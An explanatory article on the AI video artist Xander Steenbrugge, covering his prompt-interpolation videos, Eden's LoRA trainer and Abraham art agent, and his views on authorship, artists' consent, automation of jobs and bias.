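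The video combines 36 prompts, one of them "a small tribal village with huts". According to Hackaday, each prompt got 72 frames, in which its strength slowly rose and then fell as the next one came in. The video lasts more than two minutes, since a reader commenting under the article mentions pyramids at 2:04. Without overlap, the prompts would fill 2,592 frames, or 108 seconds at the cinema rate of 24 frames a second, so Steenbrugge may have used a slower frame rate or added in-between frames with other software.

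The blending itself is easy to imitate. The blog post *Smooth prompt interpolation with stable diffusion* links to the video, asks how it was done, and proposes keeping the seed fixed while mixing the noise predictions for two prompts:

prediction = (1 − w) · prediction for A + w · prediction for B

As w rises from 0 to 1, the picture changes from A to B. This is another programmer's reconstruction. Steenbrugge's own method was evidently more elaborate, since Hackaday describes dozens of feedback loops and a lot of code to keep the picture stable over time.

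Stability was hard to achieve for two reasons. First, *DiffMorpher* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that diffusion models have a "highly unstructured" latent space, which makes smooth transitions between two images more difficult than with GANs. A small step can produce a different composition, so a hill may jump sideways between frames. Second, the usual remedy, which is to start each frame from a partly noised copy of the previous one instead of from pure noise, causes other problems. With too little noise the old subject never goes away, and with too much the picture jumps. Small faults also build up from frame to frame.

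One published compromise is Replicate's *Stable Diffusion Animation*. It removes part of the noise using the midpoint between two prompts, then generates all the frames from that partly denoised image. With 50 steps and a prompt strength of 0.8, the frames share the first 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10 steps, and each runs the other 40 separately. Because the early steps settle most of the layout, the frames have similar compositions. This works for a single transition, but Steenbrugge had to join 35 in a row. He tried thousands of prompts and seeds, and Hackaday's writer was struck by how steady the background stayed. Steenbrugge talked about releasing some of his improvements as open source.

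### "Forgotten Places" and newer tools

A Hackaday reader called the video a "Nice collage, of other people's work". Cooper had similar concerns about ownership and credit in AI art, and based his next project with Steenbrugge, "Forgotten Places" (2023), on photographs of abandoned buildings by a single named artist, Jonk. According to maff.tv's *Max Cooper* (2023), Steenbrugge generated frames from the photographs, and the Ukrainian artist Nick Motion then added particle effects, edited the material and matched it to the music. Some frames showed the places as they might have looked before people left them, and others formed transitions between two pictures. Jonk took part willingly and was credited, which answers part of the objection, but the model had presumably still learned from many other people's images.

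Transitions between real photographs were a research problem at the time. In July 2023, *Interpolating Images with Diffusion Models* reported that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet shown a high-quality method for real images that differ in style or content. GANs were of little help because they reproduce most photographs poorly. Motion's editing may have hidden some of the weaker transitions.

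"Forgotten Places" is the latest known video that credits Steenbrugge. He may have made others since, but by 2024 he was building tools for other artists at Eden.

Much of what Steenbrugge programmed by hand is now a standard feature. Current video models generate many frames together, each conditioned on the others, so motion and stability no longer need a separate loop. For a project described in UCSB's *Understanding Stable Diffusion Samplers*, the maker generated still images of a corridor, a mountain and a Chinese landscape, then used Hailuo AI, a commercial video system, to produce the motion between them. Neural Frames' *AI Music Visualizer* splits a song into parts such as kick drum, snare and keys, and lets the user link each to the visuals. The company also advertises an automatic mode that takes minutes. The change is recent. 5050.dev's *Playing For Time (Dark-Side Mix)*, a Peter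 Gabriel video from early 2024, took about six months and required thousands of motion settings in Deforum, a free animation tool for Stable Diffusion.

Custom work remains useful for artists who want control over the whole process. Cunin (2026), in *Generative AI Based Artwork*, made a piece after Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire* entirely with open models on self-hosted systems. Making abstract video react closely to music is also still experimental. According to Rudnicki (2026), in *PORTFOLIO // 2026*, most current methods for making AI video follow music rely on a human body, such as a dancer, to guide the movement. Rudnicki has been testing whether images without a body can react to a track and still hold together. The GAN videos of 2019 did this by moving a single point.

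## Eden and his public views on AI

Steenbrugge founded Eden with Gene Kogan, the artist behind Abraham. Goldstein interviewed them both in September 2025 for *The creators of Abraham share the origin story*. They were already exchanging papers and technical ideas when Kogan tweeted in 2020 about Mars College, a pop-up village in the California desert, and Steenbrugge felt he had to go. Friends who saw their work kept asking how to do the same. The answer was always "become a programmer", so they decided to build something easier. Steenbrugge had built wzrd.ai for much the same reason.

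Kogan traces Eden to 2021, when it began as a repository for Abraham's software. Eden's *Press Kit* gives 2024 as the founding year, which may be when the project became a company or a public product. By 15 May 2024, Analytics Vidhya (2024) was introducing Steenbrugge as a co-founder. He works on the technical infrastructure, while Kogan leads the development of Abraham. Goldstein was not a neutral interviewer, having already worked with the team for some months, and Abraham's *Media Kit* calls Goldstein a partner at Eden. Most of what is known about the company after 2024 comes from people with a stake in it.

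### What Eden offered in 2024

*Unveiling the Intersection of Engineering and AI with Xander Steenbrugge* (Sharma, 2024) condenses a 53-minute conversation into a short first-person text, so the wording may not be exactly Steenbrugge's. At the time, Eden let artists train a model on their own images so that their work would not look like everyone else's. "Creative agents" acted between the artist and the models, and were meant to learn a person's preferences from feedback and then generate images on their behalf. For example, if an artist kept rejecting dark pictures, the agent could start prompting the model for lighter ones.

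Subscribers received credits, which they spent on making images and training a model. Steenbrugge also planned a marketplace for models and finished work, where Eden would take a small fee on each sale. He expected both people and AI agents to sell there.

He wanted Eden to be an "imagination amplifier", a term he had proposed in his 2022 interview with onepointfour.co. The term describes a generative model that turns what a person intends, often put into words, into digital content such as an image or a snippet of video. The person still supplies the story but needs much less technical skill to put it on screen.

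### Training a personal model

Eden published its trainer's code. ComfyDeploy's *How LoRa Trainer works in ComfyUI* reproduces the documentation, which describes separate modes for learning a style, a face or an object. The trainer adapts Stable Diffusion, the model Steenbrugge had used for "Voyage through Time". Training a model from scratch would take a huge number of images, but Hugging Face's *LoRA training scripts of the world, unite!* reports very good results from adapting a model this way with only a handful.

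For a style, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The program writes a caption for each of the artist's images. ChatGPT then cleans up the captions and inserts a "trainable token", in effect a new word that stands for the style.
2. Stable Diffusion handles every word as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the list for the new word until prompts that contain it give pictures closer to the artist's.
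3. Training also changes how the model draws, through a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation).
4. The artist puts the new word in a prompt, and the model draws the scene in that style.

cloneofsimo, in *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, describes learning the word first and then tuning the model around it. Eden's trainer may do both at once. Either way, the model learns from the artist's captioned images by predicting added noise, as in Stable Diffusion's original training. The loss is

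L = average of (predicted noise − actual noise)²

If the actual noise at one point is 1 and the model predicts 0.7, that point contributes 0.3² = 0.09.

The LoRA keeps the number of new weights small. A layer of the model contains a large table of weights, W, which stays as it is. Training produces a correction and adds it on top:

new weights = W + B · A

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. In the smallest case, B is a single column, such as (1, 2, 3), and A is a single row, such as (2, 0, 1). Multiplying them gives a three-by-three table with the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3), so six numbers are enough to specify nine. The saving grows with the size of the table. A 1,280 by 1,280 table has 1,638,400 weights, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 2 × 8 × 1,280 = 20,480 numbers, or 1.25% as many.

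This means training takes less compute, and the service can store a small file for each artist instead of a whole model. It also means that only part of a personal model comes from the artist. Scenario's *Basics of Model Training* describes a LoRA as a small adapter on a much larger model that can already draw almost anything. The artist's work may supply the palette and the brushwork, but the larger model learned what a horse looks like from other people's pictures.

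The trainer seems to have had modest use outside Eden. Ecosyste.ms' *LoRA trainer for SDXL and SD15* dates the code to March 2024 and lists 21 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, as of that September. A hosted copy, edenartlab's *sdxl-lora-trainer*, had about 7,900 runs by May 2026. Neither figure includes the unknown number of people who trained models on Eden's own site.

### Abraham and the other agents

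By late 2025 Eden was promoting a more ambitious project on its website, inviting artists to spend four to eight weeks training an agent that would go on making work for decades, paid for by collectors and subscribers. Eden wrote that this "isn't about uploading a dataset or tuning parameters", though it had offered artists something close to that the year before.

Abraham was the model for these agents. In *Artist in the Cloud*, Kogan had proposed an agent that autonomously creates unique and original art. To keep it unique, Kogan suggested splitting its neural network across many computers, so that nobody could download the whole model or run it alone. Abraham does not yet work this way. Kogan told Goldstein that moving agents off Eden's servers was still a goal, and that some parts of Abraham might take another five years.

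On 8 October 2025 the team put 2,500 images from 2021 on sale for 0.025 ether (a cryptocurrency) each. Eleven days later Abraham began a "covenant" to produce art daily for 13 years. According to the *Media Kit*, Abraham makes about eight drafts a day in separate group chats, supporters comment on them, and the winning draft goes on sale. The feedback is meant to shape later work. Abraham can therefore make pictures without an artist writing each prompt, but people still do much of the choosing.

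The published figures for the number of works are inconsistent. The *Media Kit* promises exactly 4,500 new works in one passage but includes the 2,500 old images in that total in another. Spirit, the token scheme attached to the agents, lists 4,745 days and about 4,067 works, which would fit a schedule with one day off a week. Kogan's short biography on the Gene Kogan website promises a work every day. Eden lists the covenant as "81% sold out" but doesn't give the total on which that percentage is based.

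Steenbrugge's own agent is Gigabrain. In September 2025 he said that it builds tools to help teams use their collective intelligence. A few months later, Eden's website advertised it as a commentator that makes AI research accessible, with a launch planned for December. The second description sounds a lot like an automated Arxiv Insights. It is unclear whether the plan changed or whether the launch took place.

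Another agent, Solienne, trained by Kristi Coronado, did appear in public. SOLIENNE records its debut at the Paris Photo fair in November 2025, with immediate sales. Eden also scheduled a full launch of its agent system for 10 December 2025 and a new group of artists for early 2026, but there is no public confirmation that either happened. The best evidence from 2026 is Gene Kogan's CV, updated on 31 July, which still lists him as a co-founder of Eden and describes Abraham as producing art daily. The program was then 285 days, or about 6%, into its covenant.

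### Collaborator or box of crayons

Steenbrugge has changed how he talks about AI and authorship. In the artist statement on his Blackdove profile, which dates from December 2019, he writes that he co-creates his works with AI models rather than creating them. Futurism quotes him as saying, "The AI does not fully create the work, and neither do I." For the 2020 AI Art Gallery, AI Art Online published his description of the creative process as "a shared interaction between man and machine".

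In an April 2022 interview with onepointfour.co, he still called the AI a collaborator, because the footage it generated overnight kept surprising him and giving him new ideas. But he also said that people naturally anthropomorphise AI systems, and that he really sees them as tools, "like a box of crayons", that have become very advanced.

The two descriptions can be consistent if "collaboration" refers to how he makes the work. The model returns something he did not plan, he changes the code, and the next batch is different again. This process doesn't require the model to want anything, and a photographer can similarly get ideas from a darkroom accident without sharing credit with the chemicals. The crayon comparison still understates the model's role, because the model can generate pictures overnight while he sleeps. His earlier statements also went beyond describing the process and gave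 the AI part of the authorship.

"Imagination amplifier" is a similarly poor description of Steenbrugge's own working method. An amplifier strengthens an existing signal, so the phrase suits someone who types in a scene they already have in mind, but his best ideas sometimes came from the output.

By 2025 Steenbrugge had moved well away from his crayon comparison. He told Goldstein that AI agents will explore visual art differently from people because "they have different incentives and goals, and their brains work differently". This is hard to reconcile with his warning about anthropomorphism, since Abraham's goals come from Kogan and its daily feedback comes from supporters. Eden was by then selling the work of agents as the work of artists, which may also be relevant.

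Steenbrugge supported this idea by saying that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has more possible configurations than there are atoms in the universe. This is true even if every pixel can only be black or white. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 3,011 digits, while the usual estimate for atoms in the observable universe has about 80. But nearly all of those images look like static. The calculation shows that nobody will run out of images, but it is little evidence of whether agents will find good ones that people would miss.

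### Artists, consent and pay

In 2022 Steenbrugge said that people who work with Photoshop or video editing software would have to "adapt or die", meaning adopt generative tools or go out of business. Two years later he sounded more sympathetic, telling Sharma that some artists feel threatened and fear for their skills and jobs, while those who embrace the tools often find that their abilities grow.

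The division has continued. In *Everyone in this AI art row has a point*, May (2026) describes creative workers arguing over a Belfast gallery's decision to show AI-generated art.

"Adapt or die" is a prediction about competition, and it may well be correct for some kinds of commercial work. It doesn't address the objection that companies trained models on artists' pictures without asking or paying them, because an illustrator who masters Stable Diffusion can still have that complaint.

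Eden asks users to confirm that they own the rights to the images they upload, but Steenbrugge admitted that the company can't verify this for every user. A drawing carries no reliable sign of who made it, so the rule relies mostly on users' honesty. RunComfy's guide to Eden's trainer even gives imitating a particular artist as an example use of the style mode. Anyone who runs the published code on their own computer also avoids Eden's upload check.

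A bigger gap is that the rule covers only the artist's own uploads. Stable Diffusion's developers had already trained it on a vast collection of web images without permission from the people who made them. An artist who trains a model on Eden with only their own paintings still depends on that collection. "Forgotten Places" also depended on it, despite its single willing photographer.

Adobe says that it trains its Firefly models only on licensed and public-domain content, and that it pays contributors to its stock library for this use. This doesn't settle whether the payments are fair, but it shows that a company can build an image model without taking whatever it finds online. Steenbrugge was interested in "provenance layers", records that track where AI-generated content came from and acknowledge everyone who contributed, though in 2024 these were still an idea for the future. For such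 records to help the artists whose work trained Stable Diffusion, someone would have to work out whose images influenced a given picture, which is very hard when a model has learned from so many.

### Jobs

In the 2024 conversation, Steenbrugge also said that more than half of current jobs could be automated within the next decade, that they would not be easily replaced, and that AI was improving far faster than people can retrain. He thought this challenged society's economic model. Sharma's text does not list the occupations or give a method for the estimate.

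The Remote Labor Index is one measure of how far automation has got. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Newer models are considerably more capable, so that score is only a starting point.

In the US Census Bureau's business surveys, a minority of businesses report using AI, although the share is higher in the information sector, which includes publishing and software firms.

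Neither the index nor the surveys measure jobs lost. The index covers remote freelance projects that end in a finished product, whereas most jobs also involve dealing with colleagues, deciding what needs doing, or physical work. A designer whose AI tools can do some of these projects might lose their job, take on more clients or charge less. The surveys count a firm as a user whether AI has replaced a department or only drafts occasional emails. They also miss jobs that disappear at a firm without AI because a competitor uses it. To test the forecast properly, researchers would need to compare employment in each occupation with what it would have been without AI, which is hard to estimate.

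"Could be automated" refers to what AI will be able to do, so his forecast could come true by 2034 even if most of the people affected still have work. The forecast is hard to reconcile with his advice to artists, because if AI improves faster than people can retrain, many of those he told to adapt won't manage it in time. He also said in 2024 that agents would take over email and accounting and free people for "more meaningful work", but this would mainly benefit those who still have a job.

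### Bias and other risks

In 2022 Steenbrugge warned that a model will adopt any biases in human data, such as racism or gender inequality, "unless we specifically engineer them against this". That is broadly right, but a model can also make a bias worse. If 70% of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model that favours the most typical picture may draw men nearly every time. Eden's personal models don't solve this, because a LoRA trained on one painter's landscapes has no examples that would correct how the underlying model draws doctors.

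At the end of that interview, he called technology "a double-edged sword". He was excited about a "metaverse" of AI-generated images, music and 3D worlds, but said he understood why so much digitisation and automation scares some people. The danger he mentioned was to people's "sense of belonging". He wanted these tools to do as much good as possible while keeping that risk low, but did not say how.

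Steenbrugge's known interviews, biographies and talk descriptions contain no statement about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), loss of human control or regulation. Kogan has said that Abraham should be able to live independently by 2038 and that people need to stay in the loop, but those are Kogan's views.
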